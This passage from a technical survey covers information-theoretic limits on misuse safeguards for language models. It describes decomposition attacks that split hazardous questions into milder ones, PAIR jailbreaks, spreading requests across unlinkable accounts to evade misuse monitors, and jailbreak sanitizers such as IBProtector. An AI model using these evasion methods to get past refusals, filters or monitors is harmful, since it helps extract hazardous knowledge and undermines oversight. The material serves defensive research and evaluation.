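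Even if each question has only a 0.5% chance of getting a real answer, about one in 20 misusers who ask ten questions will get at least one, which may leak the full 2 bits. If a misuser ignores the limit of ten and asks 200 questions, his chance of getting at least one real answer rises to 63%.

The mechanism loses so much useful information partly because it ignores content. It works like the sanitizer used to derive the upper bound on the privacy funnel, which passes on a random share of requests unchanged. A mechanism that takes S into account can do better, but it can't just withhold the harmful conclusions, because a misuser could infer them from the fact that they were withheld.

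The earlier example had four equally likely conclusions, one of them harmful. A full answer leaks 0.5 bits, so with a budget of 0.1 bits, random answering sets t = 0.2 and gives an honest user who wants to know S an average of 0.4 bits. Another mechanism never states the harmful conclusion. If a harmless conclusion is true, the mechanism states it 32% of the time, and in all other cases it returns an empty answer. An empty answer raises the probability of the harmful conclusion from 25% to 33%. This mechanism also leaks 0.1 bits on average, but it gives the honest user 0.5 bits.

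### What an honest user can still learn

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for every mechanism that keeps single answers within a budget of ε. If U is what an honest user wants to know, then

I(U;A) ≤ ε + H(U|S) + L′(S;A),

where L′ is the part of the mutual information that comes from harmless values of S. This is the single-request bound of Zamani and colleagues with the leakage split into two parts.

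The first term, ε, is the harmful leakage the developer tolerates. The second, H(U|S), is how uncertain the honest user would still be about the answer to their own question after learning the answer to the harmful one. It is large if the two questions are mostly unrelated and zero if S determines U. The third term allows for answers that make a misuser more confident of something harmless. The bound holds for every harmful question and every prior belief on the developer's lists, so the pair with the smallest right-hand side sets the limit. Adding a harmful question to the list can lower the limit but never raise it.

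When an honest user asks an unrelated question, H(U|S) equals H(U), so the bound allows a complete answer. Random answering would still give that user no answer 99.5% of the time, so the mechanism itself causes most of the loss of helpfulness in such cases.

The bound is less helpful when the questions overlap, because its third term depends on the mechanism. In the four-conclusion example, the better mechanism has L′ = 0.4, so the bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5 bits, exactly what the honest user receives. But a developer who hasn't yet chosen a mechanism knows only that L′ is at most 1.5 bits. The bound is then 1.6 bits, so the developer learns little from it about what is achievable.

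### The experiment from 2024

Glukhov and colleagues tested how much a small model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, could learn from a larger one that refused direct questions. The larger model was Llama 3.1 70B, with separate filters that screened its inputs and outputs. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry multiple-choice questions that a filter had marked as unsafe, all from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described in the previous section.

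In their method, the small model splits the original question into milder ones, sends them to the larger model and combines the answers. They compared it with PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which a model keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets the intended answer. Each attack typically had six exchanges. The leakage scores in the table come from applying the formula for harmful leakage to the probability the small model assigned to the correct answer before and after the attack.

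| Method | Small model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| splitting | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| splitting | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). It also set off the filters less often. A filter that checks one exchange at a time has little to detect when no single exchange contains the harmful answer.

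The paper's final 2025 version used 744 questions, some on cybersecurity, with four answering models and three questioning models. Glukhov and colleagues again found that splitting worked better than PAIR. Unlearning had cut one answering model's score on the biology questions from 82% to 44%, but splitting remained about as effective against it. The milder questions may have drawn on general biology, which unlearning is supposed to preserve.

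Splitting also often failed. Some of the milder questions left out context that the larger model needed, and others repeated the original question. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that one reason for the lower chemistry scores is that a question about a single fact may have no useful parts.

The scores are a rough guide to danger, since experts did not consider the WMDP questions and answers explicitly dangerous. The small model also chose from four options, which a real misuser wouldn't have. And the scores count all the information that the small model initially lacked, even if a textbook would have supplied it.

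### How quickly leakage adds up

Kaneko and Baldwin (*Bits Leaked per Query*, 2025) attacked seven models and found that the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to the information leaked per query, as long as the attacker adapted to earlier replies. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities of its words, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. Their formula for the minimum number of queries, log₂(1/error) divided by the bits leaked per query, is better read as a scaling law than as the exact minimum they claim. For a yes-or-no question, it gives 6.6 queries at a 1% error rate, although a single answer can settle the question.

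Leakage can also build up from answers that have nothing to do with the secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret, then asked for help with harmless tasks. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but a decoder trained on each model's harmless answers recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Opus. For Gemini, the answers reduced the decoder's uncertainty about a two-digit number from 6.64 bits to 0.54 bits.

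The leak probably occurs because a model told to protect a number tends to avoid it in its other output, and the number's absence is a clue. How strongly a model avoided the number was closely related to how much it leaked. Two of the eight models never leaked more than chance for numbers of four or more digits. The experiment concerns one user's secret in the model's context, not general knowledge about weapons or software. But it shows why a developer can't conclude from a perfect record of refusals that each answer leaks nothing.

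### Watching for misuse across requests

If requests are harmful only in combination, a monitor has to consider them together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests monitors that track a user's queries across separate conversations. In its tests, splitting a task outperformed the best jailbreaks. The monitors detected some clusters of harmful requests, but split tasks often got past them.

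*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines direct harm as a single request that realizes a harmful intent, and treats tasks split across several requests separately. Its harder test set mixes the parts of a split task with unrelated requests. A monitor gets credit for flagging any part, because an AI agent may do damage, such as accessing someone's credentials, several steps before it completes the task. The benchmark also assumes that nobody can list all harmful intents in advance. That is a problem for Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only the harmful questions on the developer's list.

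Monitoring becomes much harder if the misuser spreads his requests over accounts that the developer can't connect. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out what protection then costs honest users. A harmful task needs several pieces, and honest users ask for each piece too. To stop the task, the developer has to block one necessary piece. If the misuser's request for that piece looks just like d honest requests for it, blocking the piece with probability r also blocks r·d honest requests on average. Adding up the cheapest piece of every task gives a total, D. If the developer is willing to block B honest requests on average, the lowest success rate that can be guaranteed for every task is

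max(0, 1 − B/D).

This assumes that misusers don't retry. It holds even if the monitor perfectly recognizes what each request provides, because the monitor still can't identify who will combine the answers.

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on 91 small programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. If every request came from a new, unconnected account, the developer had to block 17.5% of the honest requests to stop all the tasks. If honest users returned in groups that the developer could recognize, it had to block 0.8%, because it could be more suspicious of newcomers.

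Retrying removes most of that advantage. When honest users were recognizable and at most 1% of honest requests could be blocked, the misuser's success rate was 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. None of the ten defences tested stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. A hypothetical monitor that knew who was combining the answers would have stopped every attack without blocking any honest user.

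### Accounts, time and skill

These results assume a capable misuser, but real misusers may have few accounts, little time and limited skill. Such constraints can matter because all the bounds depend on the number of questions. If independent answers carry at most 0.01 bits each, learning a 10-bit detail takes at least 1,000 of them. With a limit of 50 questions a day, that takes at least 20 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But if each answer carries 2 bits, five questions may be enough. The tasks in both splitting experiments needed only a handful of exchanges, so a daily limit would hardly have slowed them. Rate limits therefore work best alongside a mechanism that already keeps leakage per answer low.

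A developer can partly limit how many accounts a misuser has. Sun and colleagues study accounts that nobody can link to each other, and they acknowledge that public data don't show how common these are. Their remedies include reliable links between identities, payment, rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials. The identity checks and security keys in the access programmes described earlier also make each additional account harder to get. But a developer can count only the questions put to its own models. If two developers each allow 0.1 bits, a misuser who consults both may get 0.2, or more if the answers depend on each other.

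For software, the need for skill is probably the weakest part of the reply. The misuser has to know what to ask and how to assemble the answers, but in both experiments a smaller model did this. Sun and colleagues started with 491 tasks that two commercial models had refused. A 35-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed split each task once, without revising its plan, and the pieces combined into a working program for 262 of them (53%). The assembly still failed often, and the programs ran in a sandbox instead of against a defended system. The experiment of Glukhov and colleagues measured changes in a model's answers to test questions. It did not test whether a person could carry out the laboratory work that a biological attack would require.

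Limits on the number of questions also affect honest users. A security team may ask hundreds of questions a day about its own network, so it would reach a fixed per-account limit sooner than a patient misuser with several accounts.

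## Do prompt sanitizers for language models drop what a harmful answer needs?

The limits in the earlier sections apply to any sanitizer, including ones nobody has built. Most sanitizers that researchers have built for language models are designed to stop jailbreaks. A jailbreak often hides a harmful request in a story, a role or a string of meaningless characters so that the model doesn't recognize it. The sanitizer removes the disguise but leaves in the details that a harmful answer needs, so the model still has to recognize the request and refuse it.

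### How IBProtector selects words

IBProtector, from *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), was the first jailbreak defence based on the information bottleneck. A small language model called the extractor reads the prompt X and gives each token a score π between 0 and 1. During training, it keeps each token with probability π and replaces each of the others with a full stop. The result, Z, goes to the target model, whose parameters stay fixed.

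The objective starts out as a bottleneck problem,

minimize α·I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z),

where Y is the expected response and α sets how strongly to compress. For a harmless question, Y is an ordinary answer. For a jailbreak, it is a refusal.

Mutual information is too hard to compute for long texts, so Liu, Wang and colleagues train the extractor on a loss with three terms:

- The informativeness term is low if the target model, given Z, assigns a high probability to the expected response. It also penalizes differences between the model's predictions from Z and its predictions from the original prompt.
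- The compactness term is the sum of π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r)) over all tokens. It pulls the share of kept tokens towards a target r, which is one half by default.
- The continuity term is the average difference between neighbouring scores, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words.

The form of these terms prevents two trivial solutions. Minimizing I(X;Z) directly tends to keep common words such as "the", which carry little information and don't help the model answer. The compactness term avoids this by treating all tokens alike. If the loss rewarded only the correct prediction of Y, the extractor could learn an arbitrary code, such as a single odd word that always makes the model refuse. The loss penalizes such codes by comparing the predictions from Z with those from the original prompt.

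The compactness term does not limit leakage. If r is one half and every token has a score of one half, the term is zero, but about half of the tokens still reach the model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested IBProtector on two open models. They disguised harmful requests from the AdvBench collection with two attacks: PAIR, the automated rewriting method from the previous section, and GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters.

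| | Vicuna 13B, undefended | Vicuna 13B, IBProtector | LLaMA-2 7B, undefended | LLaMA-2 7B, IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR attacks that succeeded | 87.5% | 19.2% | 67.5% | 16.7% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 82.5% | 1.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Attacks of kinds not used in training | 88.6% | 18.9% | 29.0% | 0.7% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 92% | 52% | 52% | 36% |
| Harmless questions answered | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 97.0% |

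The defence was much weaker when the attacker could revise a prompt up to 20 times after seeing the result. The harmless prompts were 230 trivia questions, so the high answering rates show little about how the system treats an administrator who asks about a memory error. The rates also measure only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was as good as without the defence.

### Compressing a prompt to its intention

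*SecurityLingua*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Surrey, also trains a small model to estimate the probability that each word belongs to the user's real intention, and keeps the words above 50%. In one example, a long prompt casts the target model as a character in a detective novel who never turns down a mission. The small model compresses this to "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online".

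The system adds this sentence to the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the target model. It then passes on the user's prompt unchanged, including the part about the detective novel.

The training data was 221,000 prompts paired with shorter versions. The researchers made the pairs by asking larger models either to cut a long prompt down to its intention or to pad out a short one. GPT-4o refused more than 73% of the requests to shorten malicious prompts, so the researchers used less restrictive models for those.

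On JailbreakBench, which covers four kinds of attack, the method cut the attacks' average success rate across GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 from 35% to 1%, compared with 4% for the next best defence. GPT-4's average score on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge rose from 69.7 to 72.0, and it didn't refuse any of the questions. The method adds only about 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt. As with IBProtector, the tests of usefulness don't include dual-use requests.

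### A bottleneck instead of a funnel

The target of IBProtector's bottleneck is the expected response, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal, so the extractor has to keep the words that show why the model should refuse. In one of the paper's examples, a jailbreak asks how to injure people and ends in gibberish. The extractor keeps the words about causing physical harm and replaces much of the gibberish with full stops, and the model refuses. A sanitizer that solved the funnel would try to remove the words about harm to minimize I(S;Z). IBProtector's training would penalize removing them, because the model might then answer.

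For SecurityLingua, Z consists of the original prompt X and a summary computed from X, so the leakage I(S;Z) equals I(S;X), the highest possible value.

Both systems therefore depend on the target model to refuse once it detects a harmful request. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect better-aligned models to benefit more. Their results fit that expectation. With IBProtector in place, unfamiliar kinds of attack succeeded 18.9% of the time against Vicuna but only 0.7% against LLaMA-2, which has more safety training.

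In the three-bit example, suppose an attacker hides the request (a, b, c) in a 20-bit story unrelated to those details. Stripping away the story reduces the retained information, I(X;Z), from 23 bits to 3, but the model still receives both useful bits and both harmful bits. Removing the story does change how likely the model is to refuse.

A plainly worded dual-use request has no disguise for a sanitizer to remove. If a penetration tester names a product and asks for an exploit, the request itself states the intention, so the sanitized text is nearly the same as the original. The model must still choose whether to answer, and if it does, it can use every detail the tester supplied.

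This would change if the expected response to a dual-use request were a general answer without operational details, like those in OpenAI's safe-completion training. Training would then favor an extractor that keeps only what the general answer needs. In the three-bit example, a bottleneck that must keep both useful bits and otherwise compresses as far as possible sends a and b and drops c, so it leaks only the one unavoidable bit. As noted earlier, though, a tighter limit on size could make it keep b instead of a.

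### Newer rewriting defences

Later defences mostly aim to expose a harmful request. *SAID* (2025) has the target model extract a prompt's core intentions and rejects the whole request if any of them triggers a refusal. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) finds that extracting the intention makes jailbreaks easier to distinguish from harmless prompts.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that inserts punctuation marks into a prompt at positions chosen by an evolutionary search. The added marks disrupt the patterns that jailbreaks rely on. The method removes no words, so a model that doesn't refuse can still use all of them. In tests with 33 models and 22 types of attack, the most common score for compliance with a harmful request fell from 10 out of 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Reš and colleagues did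 not test attackers who know the insertion rule.

*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) shows most clearly how exposing a request differs from sanitizing it. It uses one model to write five versions of a prompt that are more direct than the original, and four other models to score the risk of each version from 0 to 10. The system blocks the request if the original or any rewrite scores at least 6, and passes it on unchanged if all of them score below 3. In all other cases, it sends the target model a prompt with a warning. That prompt is the riskiest rewrite if the rewrites' average score is higher than the original's score, and the original otherwise.

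The instructions forbid the rewriting model from weakening a harmful aim. Wang, Wan and Wang say they forward the riskiest rewrite because the target model is more likely to recognize and refuse it. A sanitizer that minimized leakage would forward the least risky one.

The tests of the system used three kinds of jailbreak and 300 harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from OR-Bench-Hard. Intention Analysis, an older defence in the comparison, has the model analyse the user's intention before answering.

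| Defence | Attacks stopped, Llama-3-8B-Uncensored | Harmless prompts refused | Attacks stopped, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD-GUARD | 91.4% | 8.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| SRD-GUARD without rewriting | 50.7% | 8.5% | 64.5% | 16.5% |
| Intention Analysis | 84.6% | 45.7% | 98.7% | 38.3% |

Without any defence, the models refused 5.7% and 10.0% of the harmless prompts. SRD-GUARD added only about two percentage points to these rates, while Intention Analysis raised them to around 40%. A system that brings out the intention behind a prompt can end up refusing many honest users if it then judges that intention too strictly.

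These figures measure whether the system answered or refused, not whether its answers to dual-use requests left out anything a misuser needs. Wang, Wan and Wang say their system can't always separate harmful from dual-use requests and therefore can't stop every attack without refusing some honest users.

Rewriting can also remove something useful. The same statement of a defensive purpose may be a disguise in one prompt and a real part of the task in another, and Wang, Wan and Wang find no clear linguistic boundary between the two. For example, an administrator who explains that a server can't go offline during a repair is setting a condition that the answer must meet. If the rewriter mistakes this condition for background, it removes useful information without removing anything harmful.

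### Rewriters that remove harmful content

Some rewriters try to remove the harmful part. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) includes instructions for a "Safety Rewriter", which must remove or generalize anything that could enable harm, keep the harmless goal and return only the rewritten prompt. If the target model sees nothing else, the rewriter is a sanitizer in the sense used in earlier sections. But it must also turn requests for medical, legal or financial instructions into requests for general education, so a user with an ordinary question about a medicine might get a less specific answer.

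*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of rewriting in more detail. A model first rewrites a sensitive prompt to keep the user's legitimate need and remove the harmful content. It then revises its original answer using both versions of the prompt. Finally, the researchers train the model to give the revised answers directly, without the rewriting step.

Before this training, an AI judge compared the revised answers of seven models with their original ones. For Qwen3.5 27B, the judge found the revised answer more helpful for 70% of the prompts in the Do-Not-Answer set and less helpful for 4%. For Mistral 7B, it found the revised answer more helpful for 23% and less helpful for 55%. For every model, the judge found no difference in harmfulness in more than 90% of comparisons.

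Most of the improvement came from prompts that the models would otherwise have refused. For explicitly harmful prompts in a second set, LinguaSafe, the revised answers won 63% of comparisons and lost 21%. For harmless prompts, they won 32% and lost 32%. The method therefore helps mainly by replacing a refusal with an answer to a harmless need the sender might have had. When it finds no such need, as in a request for a nurse's home address, the model still refuses.

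Manoranjan and colleagues also removed one step of the method at a time. Without prompt rewriting, the share of wins for Qwen3.5 9B changed little on Do-Not-Answer, from 48.5% to 49.7%, but on LinguaSafe the share fell from 65.3% to 53.4%. Removing answer revision was much worse. The resulting answers were less helpful than the originals for 75% of the Do-Not-Answer prompts and more helpful for only 21%.

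In this last variant, the model presumably answers only the rewritten prompt, as it would behind a sanitizer. The drop suggests that the rewritten prompts had lost information the model needed, and that access to the original made up for the loss. Limiting what the rewritten prompt leaks doesn't constrain a model that can also see the original.

How a sanitizer removes harmful content also matters. *OpenSafeIntent* sorts answers to dual-use prompts by how they handle the request. High-level answers on the original topic were often still unsafe because they could reveal mechanisms or weak points. Answers that replaced the request with a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were unsafe much less often. A sanitizer that only generalizes the wording may therefore leave much of S in place. One that substitutes another task removes more of S, but an honest user may not want that task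 done.

### Hiding personal data in prompts

Sanitizers for personal data also delete content. They have been easier to study because people can often list the details they want to hide. They typically run on the user's device and keep these details from the company that runs the model.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured how much each sensitive statement in a prompt contributes to the quality of the answer. They took 384 prompts with five such statements each, removed one statement at a time and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the prompt with and without it. A separate model scored the answers.

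| Information removed | User's task | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| social and family ties | carrying out a specific task | −14.25 |
| social and family ties | personal conversation | −2.07 |
| health | carrying out a specific task | +0.19 |
| health | personal conversation | −5.78 |
| finances | looking something up | +0.56 |

The same kind of detail can be essential for one task and a distraction in another, so a fixed list of details to delete will remove too much from some prompts. In a dual-use request, for example, a product's version number may be essential for choosing a patch but irrelevant to an explanation of how memory errors work. A sanitizer has to work out which details the task needs before it decides what to drop.

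The best way to hide a detail also depends on the task. When users wanted a specific task done, deleting health information preserved 14 more points than replacing it with invented information, which could mislead the model. In personal conversations, replacement was better by 1.6 points because the model could still respond with empathy. For a security request, a false version number might similarly lead to the wrong patch, while deleting the number would still allow a general answer.

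One detail can also reveal another, as the class of flaw reveals the product version in the earlier example. If a prompt says that someone is a student, deleting the statement that they are studying hides little. Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore also removed statements in pairs. Health information and personal interests were worth more together than the sum of their separate values, while behaviour and social status overlapped. Some of the study's most extreme figures for pairs within a single task probably rest on few prompts.

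Their own system uses a small local model to hide details from the remote model and then put them back into the answer. This works for a letter, where the remote model needs only a placeholder for a name, but it doesn't carry over to dual-use requests as a way to prevent misuse. If anyone could insert the hidden detail afterwards, a misuser can do so as easily as an honest user. Hiding a detail prevents misuse only if the model needs it to do the difficult part of the work, and then an honest user who needs that work can't get it either.

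### A "no free lunch" inequality

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, proved a general trade-off for protected prompts. A user adds random changes to a prompt before sending it to a company that may try to reconstruct the original. Let P be the distribution of the original prompts, represented as vectors, Q the distribution of the protected ones, and N a distribution that has nothing to do with the user's prompt. Then

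loss + (C₂/C₁) · leak ≥ C₂ · TV(P, N).

Here, "loss" is the fall in average usefulness when protected prompts replace the originals. "Leak" is how much better an attacker reconstructs the prompt from its protected version than from an unrelated one. TV is the total variation distance between two distributions, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The proof has three steps.

1. The leak is at least C₁ · TV(Q, N), because a protected prompt that differs from an unrelated one gives the attacker something to work with.
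2. The loss is at least C₂ · TV(P, Q), because changing the prompts makes them less useful.
3. TV(P, Q) + TV(Q, N) is at least TV(P, N), because a detour through Q can't be shorter than the direct route.

For example, if C₁ = 0.5, C₂ = 0.1 and TV(P, N) = 0.8, then loss + 0.2 · leak must be at least 0.08. If there is no leak, the user loses at least 0.08 units of usefulness, and if there is no loss, the leak is at least 0.4.

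The result depends on four assumptions:

- The conversion of prompts into vectors roughly preserves the distances between them.
- The attacker's total error over repeated attempts grows at a known rate.
- A protected prompt helps the attacker by at least a fixed fraction more than an unrelated one does.
- Only a limited share of protected prompts, at most half of TV(P, Q), come within a margin α of the best possible usefulness. C₂ is half of this margin.

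The second step depends mainly on the last assumption, which excludes the cases in which separation succeeds. In the three-bit example, a sanitizer can drop c without any loss to honest users. Every protected prompt is then as useful as possible, so the assumption fails and the inequality doesn't apply. The same is true when removing an irrelevant health detail doesn't make a prompt less useful.

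The inequality also counts reconstructing any part of the prompt as a leak. A sanitizer for dual-use requests has to hide only S, and it can do so with zero leakage if the useful and harmful parts are independent. Some requests therefore involve no trade-off between usefulness and leakage. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is better evidence about random changes to whole prompts than about a sanitizer that targets particular details.

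### When a filter has less computing power than the model

All these limits hold even for sanitizers with unlimited computing power. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a different limit, which applies to filters that run much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source that generates harmful prompts about as fast as the harmless source generates its own. These harmful prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no such filter can distinguish them from the harmless ones.

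The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even for someone with many processors. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers have proposed several designs. The original, from 1996, would fail against a large quantum computer, but some recent ones might not.

The theorem covers filters that are weaker than the model and can't inspect its internal workings while in use. Filters are usually like this because developers want them to use little compute. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model could replace the model and would need its own safeguard. They also proved versions of the theorem for slower filters, but these require the model either to share a secret key with the misuser or to have a public key that the misuser can use.

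Another of their theorems concerns filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. It applies when a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a text, can survive every edit the filter is allowed to make. A watermark may survive light paraphrasing but not wholesale deletion, so the theorem doesn't apply to the earlier sanitizer that replaces every request with one of 16 fixed questions. That sanitizer limits leakage for all prompts alike, so it doesn't need to detect harmful ones.

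This limit is one of computation rather than information. In the theorem, the text of harmful prompts differs from that of harmless ones, and a filter with enough computing power could find the difference. More computing power wouldn't help with an administrator's request where the repair and the attack depend on the same component, because the useful and harmful answers contain the same information. It also wouldn't help when an honest user and a misuser send identical text.

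The theorem proves only that some models have undetectable harmful prompts, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. A developer who has trained a model and tested it extensively may have good reason to think that it doesn't behave like that. Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a reason for caution about models whose origins or training a developer can't check, but it is not evidence that undetectable harmful prompts exist for any model in use. If time-lock puzzles exist, the theorem does rule out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model.

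## Can a harmful subject be erased from a model's internal vectors?

A developer who controls the model can change the vectors it computes from a request without changing the request's words. Concept erasure changes these vectors so that a chosen attribute can no longer be recovered from them. Researchers have mostly tested it on attributes such as gender and race, which have few possible values and are unnecessary for many tasks.

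### From words to vectors

A language model splits a request into tokens and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. BERT, an early language model, uses 768 numbers per token, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters uses 4,096. Each of the model's layers then updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for "version" can come to include information about a product named earlier in the request.

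Requests with the same meaning tend to produce similar vectors, so one edit to the vectors may cover many paraphrases that a list of forbidden words would miss. But editing vectors requires access to the model's internals, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the edit out.

If the sanitizer edits every vector at some layer, the edited vectors are the representation Z. Later layers have no other source of information about the request, so by the data processing inequality they can't recover what Z lacks. Editing only some vectors isn't enough, because the vectors of neighbouring tokens may also contain the product version. Two vectors can also reveal the version together even if neither does so alone, as with the coin toss in the earlier example. Most erasure experiments avoid this problem by using a single vector for a whole text.

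### Hiding an attribute from linear classifiers

A linear classifier bases its prediction on weighted sums of a vector's entries. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if all the groups defined by that attribute have the same mean vector. A better prediction is one with a lower average penalty, and the result holds for any convex penalty, such as the logarithmic one. The proof that equal means are sufficient has three steps.

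1. The average output of a linear classifier within a group equals its output at the group's mean vector.
2. For a convex penalty, the average penalty is at least the penalty at the average output. The classifier therefore does no better than if every vector in a group were equal to the group's mean.
3. If all the groups have the same mean, the classifier's output there is the same for every group, so a constant guess does just as well.

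The LEACE method makes the group means equal. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the components along which the means differ, and then undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the means equal, it changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For an attribute with k values, it removes at most k − 1 dimensions. To hide which of 18 parts of speech a word belongs to, LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. An older method, INLP, removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

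A non-linear classifier may still recover the attribute. Suppose a vector has two entries, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and S is whether they are equal. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so no linear classifier can predict S, and LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged. But multiplying the two entries reveals S every time, so the vectors still leak a full bit of information about S. A language model's layers are non-linear and could learn to do the same. *LEACE* therefore also tests "concept scrubbing", which repeats the erasure at every layer.

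How much erasing an attribute hurts a model's performance depends on what the attribute is used for. In one test, researchers erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and used the vectors to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. After the erasure, women and men had the same mean vector overall, but their means within a single profession could still differ.

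Scrubbing information about parts of speech did far more damage. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits for predicting each token from its frequency alone. A model can hardly write a sentence without information about which words are verbs, but it can usually recognize a person's profession without information about their gender.

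### Hiding an attribute from every reader

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) says that protection against non-linear readers "remains largely an open problem". *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can provide it without destroying other information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser without the key couldn't find it.

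Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods with stronger classifiers. The task was to infer gender from biographies, or race from tweets, with the writer's dialect as a proxy for race. After erasure with the best earlier method, the classifiers still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders that gradually reduce a measure of statistical dependence which, in theory, is zero only if Z and S are independent. Obliviator brought the classifiers close to chance on all three datasets.

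It also preserved more useful information when the vectors came from more capable models. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss reflects how a model has learned to encode the two attributes, not necessarily a real-world link between them. This can explain only part of the loss, because if some professions employ more women than others, the limit I(U;Z) ≤ H(U|S) applies at zero leakage, whichever model produced the vectors.

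The losses grew when the researchers skewed the data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones were in the other. They attribute this to a biased estimate of dependence. But if happy and sad tweets are equally common, mood and dialect share 0.28 bits of information in such a sample, so no method could completely erase one without losing some information about the other.

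*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) shows that much of the remaining loss was avoidable. Its method trains an encoder to turn the original vector X into Z, and a decoder to rebuild X from Z and the attribute S. The training penalizes reconstruction errors and any dependence between Z and S. Because the decoder receives S separately, Z doesn't need to contain it.

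If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of S, then I(X;Z) = H(X|S), the most information about X that any representation can keep at zero leakage. This follows from the earlier formula, because the loss H(X|S,Z) is zero if S and Z together determine X. The theorem assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the vector, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are otherwise incompatible. Training also only approximates perfect reconstruction and the independence of Z from S.

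The table shows their results on biographies from 28 professions. Obliviator's two figures differ mostly because it had access to profession labels during erasure in only one of the two cases. The new method did not have access to these labels.

| Source of the vectors | Gender guessed correctly | Profession predicted, new method | Profession predicted, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
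| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

A score of 56% for gender is close to chance. The Llama result looks best for professions partly because its vectors still retain more information about gender.

### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) starts from the ceiling H(X|S) and constructs erasers meant to reach it. It assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, that they outnumber the attribute values, and that no vector occurs with more than one attribute value. The eraser receives only the vector X, but the last assumption means that X determines S, so this is the favourable case in which the sanitizer has access to the harmful part. The ceiling is then H(X) − H(S), so hiding a yes-or-no attribute need never remove more than one bit of information.

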